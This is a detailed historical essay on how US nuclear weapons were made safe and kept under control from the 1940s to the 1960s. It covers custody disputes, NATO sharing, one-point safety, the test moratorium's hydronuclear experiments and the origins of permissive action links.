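# Scientists, permissive action links and the safety engineering of nuclear weapons

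## How were nuclear weapons kept safe and under control before coded locks?

Until the late 1950s, the United States stored the fissile core of each nuclear bomb apart from the rest, and a civilian agency held the cores. Then American weapons became sealed, ready to fire and widely dispersed. In response, scientists at the American weapons laboratories and members of Congress pressed for permissive action links, or PALs, often over the objections of the armed services. A PAL is a coded switch in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it had stationed in Europe for use by its NATO allies. The changes of the late 1950s also led the laboratories to begin working, in the same period as PALs, on warheads that would not produce a nuclear explosion if the aircraft carrying them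 crashed and burned.

Political leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when the proper authority orders its use and never to explode at any other time. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, named a documentary film *Always/Never* after these requirements, and lists accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent among the things that "never" has to cover. In an extract posted as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and concludes that political leaders have asked the impossible of the military commands. The requirements conflict in the hardware because any switch that holds the firing circuit open in peacetime might fail to close in war.

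The first priority was that a bomb should always work when used. In the 1940s the United States had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for only a few bombs, and designers at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, set a goal of less than one failure in 50,000 uses. To reach it they duplicated parts, some as ordinary as the clock timers from household ovens, according to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*.

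William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about three decades, divides the "never" side into disciplines that outsiders often confuse. Nuclear detonation safety concerns accidents, such as a fire or a dropped bomb. Security concerns physical possession, and covers fences, guards and badges. Stevens defines use control as an adversary's chance of producing a nuclear detonation after getting past the physical protection. Engineers could set a numerical target for safety but could not sensibly set one for use control, because that chance depends on who the adversary is and what the adversary knows. The field now uses the word "surety" for all three. Custody is a separate idea and means possessing and guarding a weapon, which is different from being able to set it off.

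### From capsules to sealed pits

An implosion weapon surrounds a piece of fissile metal, plutonium or enriched uranium, with high explosive. Detonators set off the explosive on all sides at once, and the blast squeezes the metal until it can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. A hydrogen bomb uses such a device, called the primary, to trigger a larger fusion stage.

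Early implosion bombs had a hollow center, called the pit, and a removable capsule that held the fissile metal. On the Mark 4, which entered the stockpile in 1949, the crew inserted the capsule only after takeoff. A fire or explosion in a stored bomb could kill people nearby but could not set off a nuclear explosion, because the fissile metal was kept elsewhere. Stevens calls this control absolute except against deliberate human action. Even soldiers who wanted to use a bomb without orders would have had to get the capsule from a civilian custodian in another building. Stored bombs also had no electrical power, since their batteries, which lasted less than a month once charged, were installed only when a crew was preparing for a strike.

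The wiring was less reassuring. As an Army officer in 1952–53, Stevens watched a training exercise on a practice weapon with inert explosive. A technician saw an abnormal reading and pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe, but the detonator wires fired. In a live weapon, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the storage bunker.

Demands for faster reaction and smaller warheads ended the capsule system. In 1955 the United States first tested a boosted primary, which contained small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fission heats the hydrogen until it fuses, and the fusion releases a burst of neutrons that split much more of the metal than would otherwise split. A boosted primary could be far smaller and lighter, which suited it to missiles. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) report in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that boosting made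 it much harder, and in some cases impossible, to keep the metal and the explosive apart by mechanical means.

In the new sealed-pit weapons, workers installed the fissile metal permanently inside the explosive at the factory. The first, the W25 warhead for the Air Force's Genie air-defense missile, went into production in 1957. At about the same time, Sandia introduced thermal batteries, packs of dry chemicals that stay inert until an electrical pulse heats them and have no practical shelf-life limit. Engineers spoke of a "wooden bomb" because troops could store it with hardly more care than a piece of wood.

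A sealed-pit weapon in storage therefore contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion. Its safety now depended on how the design would behave in an accident rather than on where people put the core. Designers had to consider whether explosive set off at a single point could start a chain reaction (a weapon in which it can't is called one-point safe) and whether stray current could reach the detonators. Stevens gives the threshold for these risks as one nuclear detonation in a million exposures, though the military requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons were looser, at one in 20,000 to one in 100,000.

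Sandia's managers were slow to see the importance of nuclear safety. When Del Olson, an engineer there, had trouble with a safing switch that threatened to delay a weapon, a vice president, Robert Poole, made it clear that the schedule would not slip. Olson's group fixed the switch in time, but Stevens tells the story as evidence of how little top management cared about safety at first. Pressure for change came from outside Sandia early in 1957, when Donald Quarles, a former Sandia president who had become Secretary of the Air Force, grew worried about carrying the W25 on interceptor aircraft. His concern led to a review board of military officers, which examined 14 sealed-pit projects in under seven weeks and issued 18 recommendations, some of them for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs.

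### Who held the weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, owned the weapons and the laboratories. Los Alamos and a second laboratory at Livermore, California, designed the nuclear parts, and Sandia designed the electrical systems that armed and fired them. The Army, Navy and Air Force stated what weapons they needed and supplied the aircraft, missiles and crews. Congress oversaw both the AEC and the military through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives could hold hearings and act on legislation. From 1954 the law required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to keep the committee fully and currently informed.

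The 1946 law gave the AEC custody of every weapon, though the President could order deliveries to the armed forces. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), traces the services' campaign to gain custody themselves. In July 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to hand over the stockpile. The military argued that commanders should not depend on a second agency for their weapons, and that troops who would use a bomb needed experience handling it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Truman refused the request, calling custody "the proper function of the civil authorities."

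By 1950, one storage site had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel. The military personnel were already inspecting and maintaining the weapons, so Bradbury's objection was much weaker. When the Korean War began, Truman allowed non-nuclear assemblies to be sent to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of nuclear components, which went to Guam.

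In 1955 President Eisenhower divided the weapons at dispersed bases by explosive yield. The military took custody of those up to 600 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the larger ones and had to post civilian custodians wherever those weapons went. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian employee aboard a warship or ammunition ship could reveal what the ship was carrying. From February 1957 military officers served as the AEC's custodians at all the dispersed sites, so civilian custody became largely nominal. Early in 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of every dispersed weapon, and the AEC kept only a reserve at storage sites. By then the stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000.

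The cores of older bombs were kept apart from the rest of the weapon, and a different agency held them. A sealed-pit weapon at a military base in 1959 had neither safeguard.

### American weapons for allied forces

This mattered most in Europe. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to stockpile American warheads there for allied as well as American forces. Records in the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* show that the West German and Italian governments did not object to weapons on their soil or ask when or how anyone might use them.

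Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred anyone, including foreign governments, from possessing an American nuclear weapon. Amendments in 1958 let Washington share more design information and some non-nuclear parts with allies, under agreements that had to be submitted to Congress for 60 days. Defense officials assured the Joint Committee at the time that the nuclear components would stay in American custody, separate from the aircraft or missile. In practice, the Pentagon considered a weapon to be in American custody if an outsider would need "an act of force" to get at it.

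The agreements with host governments added little control. In February 1961, State Department officials noted that a typical agreement made the United States responsible for custody without defining how it would exercise control. The Pentagon had sent those officials the technical details only on January 30.

The host country protected the site from outside attack, and an American detachment controlled the weapons. How the Americans kept control depended on how fast a weapon had to fire. Warheads for slower systems, such as the Honest John rocket, stayed in storage. If an American commander ordered one onto its rocket in a crisis, an American custodian kept the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate. Some Nike Hercules air-defense missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads attached, so for these the Americans kept the arming plug, the igniters for the rocket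 motor and control of the firing console.

For the Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiter missiles meant for Italy and Turkey, removing a part from the warhead would have taken too long. Launching these missiles instead required two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an allied officer. The Defense Department argued that the American officer's power to prevent a launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, considered it joint control, which fell short of the exclusive custody Congress had intended. His reading fits the hardware better, since a launch needed both countries to agree.

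Aircraft on alert made the rule even harder to follow. Quick reaction alert meant keeping armed aircraft or missiles ready to go within minutes. By early 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had authorized the allies he believed capable of it to keep two aircraft per squadron on 15-minute alert. A complete American bomb could now be loaded on an aircraft with an allied pilot, and an American custodian had to keep the bomb under control until Norstad released it.

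Anderson held that loading the bomb already put it in joint custody. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman at a hearing that February, was more lenient about interceptors on the ground, and accepted that guarding a parked aircraft was close to guarding a storage bunker. But he thought the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. The State and Defense Departments replied that the arrangements on the ground were lawful, and that the President could let the aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. The dispute was still unresolved when the Joint Committee sent members to inspect the bases late in 1960. The American bombs in Europe today are stored in underground vaults instead of on aircraft, and the United States still holds the codes to arm them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

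### Directive 5030.15

Alert duty had also caused problems in the United States. Stevens recalls that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, put part of its force on ground alert about a year before it received sealed-pit bombs. The aircraft carried older bombs with the capsules already in their insertion mechanisms, which made them less safe than was acceptable in peacetime. Nobody told the AEC, and the Air Force's safety reviewers overlooked these bombs until the warm capsules began to cause reliability problems.

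Those reviewers belonged to a group that the Air Force had set up in New Mexico in 1957 to study each weapon together with its aircraft or missile, its crew and its procedures. Stevens credits an early member, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, with the idea that hardware alone could not make weapons safe enough, and that the troops' disciplined conduct had to count as part of the system. The group called any safety provision, whether in hardware or in conduct, a "positive measure." By June 1960 the group had completed about 70 studies or reviews.

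On June 10, 1960 the Defense Department extended this practice to all the services in Directive 5030.15, which it had drafted jointly with the AEC. The President would approve safety rules for each weapon system, and every system had to meet four standards. There had to be positive measures to:

1. prevent weapons in accidents or incidents, and weapons that a crew jettisons, from producing a nuclear yield;
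2. prevent deliberate arming, launching, firing or releasing, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent inadvertent arming, launching, firing or releasing;
4. ensure adequate security.

The first standard concerns a nuclear explosion, so it is mainly the designers' responsibility. The second and third concern acts, so a crew that drops a bomb without orders breaches the second even if the bomb never goes off. For the fourth, the reviewers checked that a site had measures such as fences and badges, and left other inspectors to judge whether they were adequate. The overall goal was the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements." Stevens reports that people in the field read this as favoring safety, although the wording means that safety has to fit around the operational requirements.

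When the directive came out, the second standard depended mostly on people. In January 1958, the Air Force group reviewing the warhead for Thor and Jupiter had warned, in a stock paragraph in its findings, that a person who knew the circuits of any warhead it had studied could detonate that warhead with a little equipment and time, and that physical security was therefore the primary deterrent. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer responsible for the warhead's electrical system, objected to relying on guards and had switches added that closed only after sensing the motion of a real launch. The switches were meant to catch mistakes by friendly troops handling the warhead. To prevent deliberate misuse, the services still depended on custodians, guards and fences.

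## What is one-point safety, and what went wrong during the 1958–1961 test moratorium?

The detonators in an implosion weapon normally set off its explosive on all sides at once, but an accident is more likely to set it off in one place, where a fragment strikes or a fire burns hottest. The detonation then squeezes the fissile metal unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point in the explosive yields essentially no nuclear energy. The explosive can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium.

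Military requirements from 1963, which Stevens quotes, gave a numerical limit for "essentially no." If anything other than the normal firing signals set off the explosive, the nuclear yield was not to exceed the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive, roughly one eight-millionth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The 1963 wording gave no probability, but people in the field considered a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit acceptable.

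The omission mattered in 1967 and 1968, when it emerged that a detonation starting at one particular point had about one chance in 1,000 of producing a nuclear yield. One could argue that an accident would rarely set off the explosive at exactly that point. If the chance of that was also one in 1,000, the combined chance was one in a million. Stevens distrusts this kind of arithmetic because it tends to hide how errors in each estimate compound. On April 3, 1968, the Defense Department sent the AEC a stricter wording, which is still the American standard: if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Because the rule assumes that the detonation has already happened, designers can't count the low probability of an accident starting it at the most dangerous point.

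### Why designers had to test for it

In the 1950s nobody could calculate reliably whether a new primary was one-point safe. A detonation that starts on one side is a three-dimensional problem, and the computers and physical models of the time could not handle it. Designers also lacked good data on how plutonium and uranium behave under the pressures involved. Laboratory experiments could not settle the question unless they used explosive to compress real fissile material.

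The laboratories tested a design by building the device, setting off its explosive at one point and measuring the result. A safe design released almost no nuclear energy, while an unsafe one could release the equivalent of tons of explosive. Thorn and Westervelt count 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, more than a third of them safety tests. A bad result sometimes made further development tests necessary. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, report that some of the 88 safety tests the United States had acknowledged by then exceeded the four-pound limit by tens or hundreds of tons. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a complete ban on nuclear testing.

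In 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing on October 31. The laboratories devoted almost all their last series, in Nevada that September and October, to one-point safety. Some designs whose full yield was already proven seemed to pass, and others failed for reasons nobody understood. The Soviet Union held two more tests in November and then stopped too. Meanwhile the United States kept producing and deploying the designs that seemed to have passed.

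### The Osborne–Sayer memo

The designers at Los Alamos had no new tests to prepare, so they had time to go back over the puzzling results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, writing for the group that designed fission weapons, reported that the safety of a design seemed to depend critically on where in the explosive the detonation began, which they considered a grave finding.

This explained the failures in the last series but also cast doubt on the tests that had passed. Each test had set off the explosive at one chosen point, and a good result there meant little if setting it off at another point would be much worse. Osborne and Sayer warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe. Calculations and non-nuclear experiments could not settle the question.

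Four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958 were now in doubt. The military halted production of some weapons and severely restricted how troops could handle them. The B28, a new hydrogen bomb, was one of the suspect weapons. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), who all worked at Livermore, recount in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that its production and delivery slowed drastically and that the Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. They write that the bomb was in effect "grounded."

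Los Alamos saw two responsible options. It could redesign the weapons, which seemed impossible without nuclear tests. Or it could add mechanical safing, a device inside the warhead that physically prevents a nuclear yield until the weapon arms. The laboratory strongly disliked mechanical safing, which was not feasible in some important cases.

### Thirty-five small experiments

Los Alamos found a way to study the problem without a nuclear explosion, using hydronuclear experiments. These use real explosive, usually arranged as in a weapon, but so little fissile material that it releases at most a trace of fission energy. They are called hydronuclear because the metal flows like a fluid under the pressure of the explosive.

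The laboratory proposed a series of these experiments on August 26, 1959. The first shot would contain so little fissile material that no nuclear reaction could occur. Each later shot would add a little more, until instruments detected neutrons multiplying in a reaction that still died out on its own. The series would end below an agreed limit on energy. The designers expected to use the measurements to judge how the real weapon would behave. A different weapon, or a different point of detonation, would need its own series.

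The moratorium was voluntary, and nobody had discussed whether it covered experiments this small. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on a clear answer. Even if the government never made the work public, the staff had to be able to trust that it was honest and fitted national policy, and that Eisenhower personally understood "the full implications of the experiments."

In September John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, wrote that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. The work would take place underground at Los Alamos. The government would say nothing for the moment but would keep an announcement ready. On December 18 McCone told Eisenhower that no shot would yield more than the equivalent of one pound of explosive. Eleven days later Eisenhower said publicly that the country would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the suspension. A message to Bradbury dated December 31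 confirmed the President's approval and stated that such an experiment was not a nuclear weapon test under the moratorium.

The first shot took place on January 12, 1960. Eight more followed by February 11, each planned from the results of the one before. A second, shorter series set off the explosive at a different point and ended on March 15. The team then repeated the process on another stockpiled weapon. By April 1 the team had answered the most urgent safety questions. It had fired every shot 50 to 100 feet underground, and the largest had released about a thousandth of a pound.

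The next experiments measured how the fissile metals behaved under pressure, again with yields of about a thousandth of a pound. Safety work then resumed on a weapon that was about to enter production. The results were discouraging, and the largest yield was about a hundredth of a pound. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, and Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada.

The highest yield, four-tenths of a pound, came in June 1961 from a different kind of shot, which used a modified weapon without boosting. Thorn and Westervelt call it a criticality experiment but do not give its purpose. Cochran and Paine infer that it was done for the W54, a very small battlefield warhead that had entered early production that April, probably to reassure the military about the warhead's yield. If they are right, at least one shot in a program that began as a safety measure helped develop a new weapon.

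The program remained almost unknown outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir. Reviewing the book, Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of nuclear testing, accepted that these were not bomb tests "because there was no nuclear yield," although some of the shots did have a tiny yield.

### What Los Alamos could fix, and what had to wait

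Hydronuclear experiments could show that a design was unsafe, and sometimes what a safe version would look like, but not that the safe version would work in war. Boosting begins only after a primary has released far more energy than any such experiment allows, so the experiments revealed almost nothing about a boosted weapon's full yield.

Los Alamos was lucky with the first weapon studied, because it had already tested a safer version at full yield well before the moratorium. It could therefore modify the bombs in the stockpile and switch production to that version. Thorn and Westervelt do not name the weapon, but Miller and colleagues give the same account of the B28.

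Thorn and Westervelt argue that this change proved valuable in January 1966, when an American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain. The fall set off conventional explosive in its bombs without producing a nuclear yield. They estimate that an unmodified weapon would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear yield. They do not publish the calculation, and the ratio alone does not show how likely a nuclear explosion would have been. If the modified bomb only just met the later standard of one in a million, the older version would have had more than one chance in 1,000 of a nuclear yield once its explosive went off at a single point.

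The weapon that was about to enter production had no such tested alternative. Los Alamos could specify a safe version but did not know what its yield would be, so production had to wait. After the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, the hydronuclear program ended and the United States resumed full nuclear tests. It needed a long series of them to arrive at a design that was both safe and powerful enough.

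Other warheads had similar histories. In 1961, Los Alamos concluded that the primary of the B43 bomb was not one-point safe under all conditions, a problem that also required a long series of tests. Miller and colleagues list similar problems in the W44 antisubmarine warhead, the W50 for the Pershing missile, the W59 for the first Minuteman missile and the B57 bomb.

A safety improvement made without a test could also ruin a weapon. In 1959 an unexpectedly sensitive explosive caused two accidents at Los Alamos that killed six people. The laboratory had chosen the same explosive for the W52, the warhead of the Army's Sergeant missile, and replaced it with a safer and somewhat less energetic one. The laboratory could not test the change during the moratorium, and its scientists were so confident in their calculations that they did not test it immediately afterward either. The W52 entered the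 stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. Los Alamos successfully tested a corrected design within three months.

### The Polaris warhead

Livermore's W47 was the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. When the moratorium began, the laboratory had not managed to make the primary inherently one-point safe, meaning safe by design alone, and it could no longer hold the tests it needed to do so. It instead fitted the kind of mechanical safing device that Los Alamos had been reluctant to use. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers were fully confident in the W47.

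A device of this kind makes a weapon safer by adding a part that has to move before the weapon can work. In the W47, chemical corrosion eventually interfered with that movement. Technicians who examined samples from the stockpile found that in many of them the mechanism would not complete its arming operation. Miller and colleagues conclude, without giving a percentage, that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged.

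A live firing in 1962 did not reveal the fault. The submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris missile at a target about a thousand miles away, and its W47 warhead exploded as intended, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021). A single success could not rule out a fault that affected only some warheads, and affected more of them as they aged.

Livermore found no workable repair for the mechanism, so it replaced the whole primary with one it knew to be one-point safe. It needed a nuclear test to certify the new warhead. For some years, the country had a missile force in which the part that protected the warheads against accidental explosion would also have stopped many of them from exploding in war.

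Mechanical safing still had influential supporters. In April 1966, after the Palomares crash, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller called for an urgent study of it. If mechanical safing proved feasible, the committee wanted it built into every future bomb and warhead and added to every existing bomb. That December, Marvin Martin, a Livermore scientist, proposed a version based on the laboratory's designs from the early 1960s. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller urging caution. He objected that the scheme would mix nuclear safety with use control, which weapon designers had kept separate as a matter of policy.

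Mechanical safing also protects a weapon only while it is in place. In 1967 engineers were preparing Project Gasbuggy, which used a nuclear explosion to release natural gas from rock in New Mexico. The nuclear explosive's primary was not one-point safe, and Livermore planned to remove the mechanical safing before lowering the explosive down the shaft. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety study group, objected, and the project postponed the shot so that engineers could remove the safing after the explosive was underground. According to Stevens, Livermore's test director attacked Reed personally and tried unsuccessfully to have him removed from safety groups.

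### Does safety require nuclear testing?

Thorn and Westervelt published their account in 1987, when Congress was considering tighter limits on nuclear tests. They argued that a country that relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. A tested replacement for the first unsafe weapon had been available only by chance. Less than a year into the moratorium, many of the testing staff at Los Alamos had moved to other work, and the laboratory had to assemble a new team.

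The moratorium kept Los Alamos and Livermore from fixing unsafe designs in the usual way. But the flaw in the B28 was there before the moratorium, and earlier tests had missed it because they used the wrong detonation points. Osborne and Sayer found it by analyzing old data, which the pause in testing gave them time to do.

Later in 1987 Miller and colleagues made a broader case to Congress. A third of the weapon designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had also revealed the problem. Critics answered that the weapons had not been thoroughly tested before deployment. This criticism has some merit, since the United States added seven new designs during the moratorium. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, because nobody can afford to fire it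 under every condition it might face, and that experts had considered each of these designs adequately tested when it entered service.

Members of Congress had also asked Livermore to let Ray Kidder, one of its own physicists, study the question. His review, published as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kidder examined 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited and found that their problems had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. On one-point safety, the dates support Kidder's conclusion, because nearly all the cases that Miller and colleagues list involve designs from the years around the moratorium, when boosted primaries were new. The exception is a more recent Livermore weapon, which they could not name for secrecy reasons, that needed a test to settle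 a new concern.

The NRDC went further and wanted to ban hydronuclear experiments. Cochran and Paine argue that the experiments would add little to the safety of existing American weapons, but would help other countries develop new ones and make a test ban harder to police. If a deployed warhead turned out to be unsafe, they write, the government could add mechanical safing, change how troops stored and handled it, or replace it with a safer one.

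The United States had tried all three by the end of the 1960s. Mechanical safing disabled much of the Polaris force. Handling restrictions kept the B28 out of use when commanders wanted it. Substitution worked, but only where a safer design had already been tested. The case made by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) therefore depends on how many such designs exist. Cochran and Paine point out that by 1995 the United States had enough fully tested primaries known to be one-point safe, at least for the most likely accidents. An earlier NRDC paper, *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?*, adds that modern boosted primaries contain so little fissile material that they are inherently one-point safe. In 1959 Los Alamos had neither enough tested, safe primaries nor these modern designs.

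Improving a weapon's safety can be harder than maintaining it. When engineers modernized the B61 bomb, they added coded locks and other safety and security features without a nuclear test. But they needed tests to switch to insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by fire or impact, because that changed the primary itself. Even Kidder, in 1991 reports in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, estimated how many tests particular safety upgrades would require.

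The United States has not held a nuclear test since 1992. In 1995 its negotiators were still trying to keep experiments with yields of up to four pounds legal under a worldwide test ban. The United States then settled on a ban on any nuclear yield, which also rules out hydronuclear experiments. It signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never approved it.

George Miller, the lead author of the 1987 report to Congress, has since reached a different conclusion. In 1992 he told Congress that it would be imprudent to restrict tests further. He later became director of Livermore and helped to build the program that maintains the weapons without testing. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) judges that the United States does not currently need nuclear tests to keep its warheads safe and reliable, and that hydronuclear experiments cost too much for the data they provide.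 The main reason is better calculation. Computers are about ten million times more powerful than they were 30 years ago, and designers can check three-dimensional simulations against the records of past tests.

Miller was answering Mark Schneider, a defense analyst who had called for renewed testing that September and complained that the present rules forbid even one-point safety tests. Miller's assurance covers only designs that stay close to ones the country has already tested. Much of the evidence for it is secret, and Miller recommends a new outside review because the last comparable one dates from 1999.

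Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021), in *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail*, also advise against testing for now, mainly because other countries would probably follow. They would reconsider if a single fault turned up across much of the arsenal. They are less comfortable than Miller with how the United States certifies its weapons each year. They think the process involves an inherent conflict of interest, and they want a standing independent body to review the results.

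## Who found that American custody of NATO warheads was weak?

One-point safety limits what an accident can do to a weapon, but it doesn't stop a person from setting off the weapon in the normal way without authority. In the late 1950s an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force, and a few engineers at the weapons laboratories began to study that danger. Members of Congress became aware of it separately, through a legal dispute over who possessed the American bombs in Europe. In December 1960 a weapon designer from Los Alamos joined a congressional tour of NATO bases, which brought the two groups' concerns together.

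### RAND and the laboratories

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), the RAND analyst Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. He also wanted more environmental sensing devices, which are switches that close only after sensing the conditions of real delivery, such as missile acceleration. During the study he visited Sandia, where engineers were already working on such switches. Stevens credits Iklé with what may be the first version of the PAL idea, a lock sealed inside the warhead.

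Iklé's study drew national attention to the risk and helped bring about the program for checking the reliability of people in sensitive nuclear jobs, but it did not itself put locks on weapons. Livermore did the most to follow it up. Johnny Foster, later the laboratory's director, started a research program under Marvin Gustavson, partly in connection with Iklé's work, and this group pursued a tamper-resistant lock.

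The laboratories' own warnings began with a question from Donald Quarles, the former Sandia president who had worried about sealed-pit weapons on interceptors. In July 1957 Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the AEC how it could make nuclear weapons safer. The three laboratories agreed that Sandia would write the answer, and the job went to Carl Carlson, a Sandia engineer who was in touch with Iklé. Carlson began with past accidents. He found little data on them, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no channel for informing Sandia's engineers of the next one.

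Carlson concluded that the electrical systems of weapons and aircraft offered the best opportunities for improvement. Livermore preferred mechanical safing at the time, and the laboratories took about a year to agree on their first joint safety statement, which they issued in February 1959. Carlson's proposals included a cockpit switch that would require a second crew member to confirm the release of a bomb. To hinder deliberate misuse, he suggested a locked cap over the connector through which a warhead receives its signals. The AEC's designers made little use of the cap, but the Army later put it on Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles that were already in the field.

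When the laboratories wrote again in 1961, many more weapons were on alert, some of them with allied forces. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* described several ways someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. A crew might act on faulty local intelligence or misread a nuclear accident nearby. A saboteur or a mentally ill person might get at a weapon, or somebody might take over weapons stationed with non-American forces. Honest mistakes were also harder to predict among those forces, because crews might misunderstand training given in a foreign language.

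The laboratories recommended that the government seriously consider coded control for all weapons on ready alert and all weapons deployed with non-American forces. This would have covered American crews as well as allied ones. The laboratories also cautioned that a badly planned control system could let an enemy disable a large part of the American arsenal.

The three laboratories were less united than their joint statement suggests. Stevens took over the draft in August 1961 and tried to cut a section by Gustavson, which he considered a hard sell for an extreme version of the PAL. Gustavson answered that he had already toned it down as far as he would, and that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if Sandia kept cutting. Sandia gave way, and the laboratories published the statement in October 1961, ten months after the congressional tour, so it supported a campaign already under way.

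### The leak of February 1960

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a different complaint. To get the law amended in 1958, its members had repeated the Defense Department's assurances about American custody to the rest of Congress. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, described the problem in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* as one of "keeping faith" with Congress. He allowed that there might be good technical and operational reasons for putting warheads on allied missiles. But he objected that the Pentagon had made the change without telling Congress, and that the committee officially learned of the two-key system only when it asked.

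On February 2, 1960, executive branch officials appeared before the committee in closed session. The immediate issue was the administration's proposal to supply Genie air-defense rockets for British Lightning interceptors. This would have put American nuclear warheads on aircraft under British operational control before any war began.

The next morning a New York newspaper ran a story whose writer evidently knew what the session had been about. The story led to a discussion of nuclear sharing at President Eisenhower's press conference that morning. Senator Anderson, as chairman, felt obliged to respond in the afternoon. He recalled that officials had testified "time after time" that completed weapons would not leave American custody, and said he assumed the President would ask Congress to change the law before sharing any.

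More stories followed, and Ramey reports, citing the "grapevine," that they came from inside the administration. In March a Baltimore newspaper reported a belief among officials that the law should change because purely American custody of warheads could waste precious time in an attack. Correspondents then toured a Thor missile base in England, and photographs of the two-key system appeared in print, although the Defense Department still classified information about the system as secret. Ramey concluded that strict secrecy combined with selective leaks let officials manipulate public discussion.

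Ramey worked for one side in this dispute, and his evidence about who leaked the closed session is hearsay. The photographs are stronger evidence, since reporters could hardly have toured a missile base without official permission. Committee members who obeyed the secrecy rules could not answer such stories in detail.

The committee had other means of pressure. At its request, the government had held up the Genie plan since late 1959, and the program ran out of money in the summer of 1960. In May 1960, Anderson also proposed a bill that would have openly allowed joint possession of weapons with allies, subject to Congress's approval of the arrangements. The administration did not want such a law. As late as December 28, 1960, the State Department told the committee that legislation on joint possession would limit American freedom of action. Anderson was trying to bring the existing practice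 under the law, but the administration preferred to keep interpreting current law as allowing it.

The committee had also told Ramey's staff to study custody. Ramey wrote that "fictions" had developed between the AEC and the Pentagon about who was responsible for weapons, and asked whether the United States was now applying the same fictions to its allies.

### Fifteen installations in eight countries

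In the fall of 1960 the committee authorized a subcommittee to inspect the weapons in Europe. Representative Holifield led it, and the other members were Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Craig Hosmer, Wayne Aspinall and Jack Westland. Three of the five were Republicans, which made their findings harder to dismiss as a partisan attack on Eisenhower. Harold Agnew, who headed the weapons division at Los Alamos and later directed the laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. The group visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey.

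Committee members found complete American bombs on allied aircraft. Norstad had decided in January 1960 to allow this under his alert orders, and the procedures had taken effect in July, but the Pentagon had not told the committee beforehand. In each country they visited, members also found that allied crews received little or no restricted technical information, even where Washington had already given it to their governments. The Pentagon had justified the 1958 amendments partly by the need to share such information.

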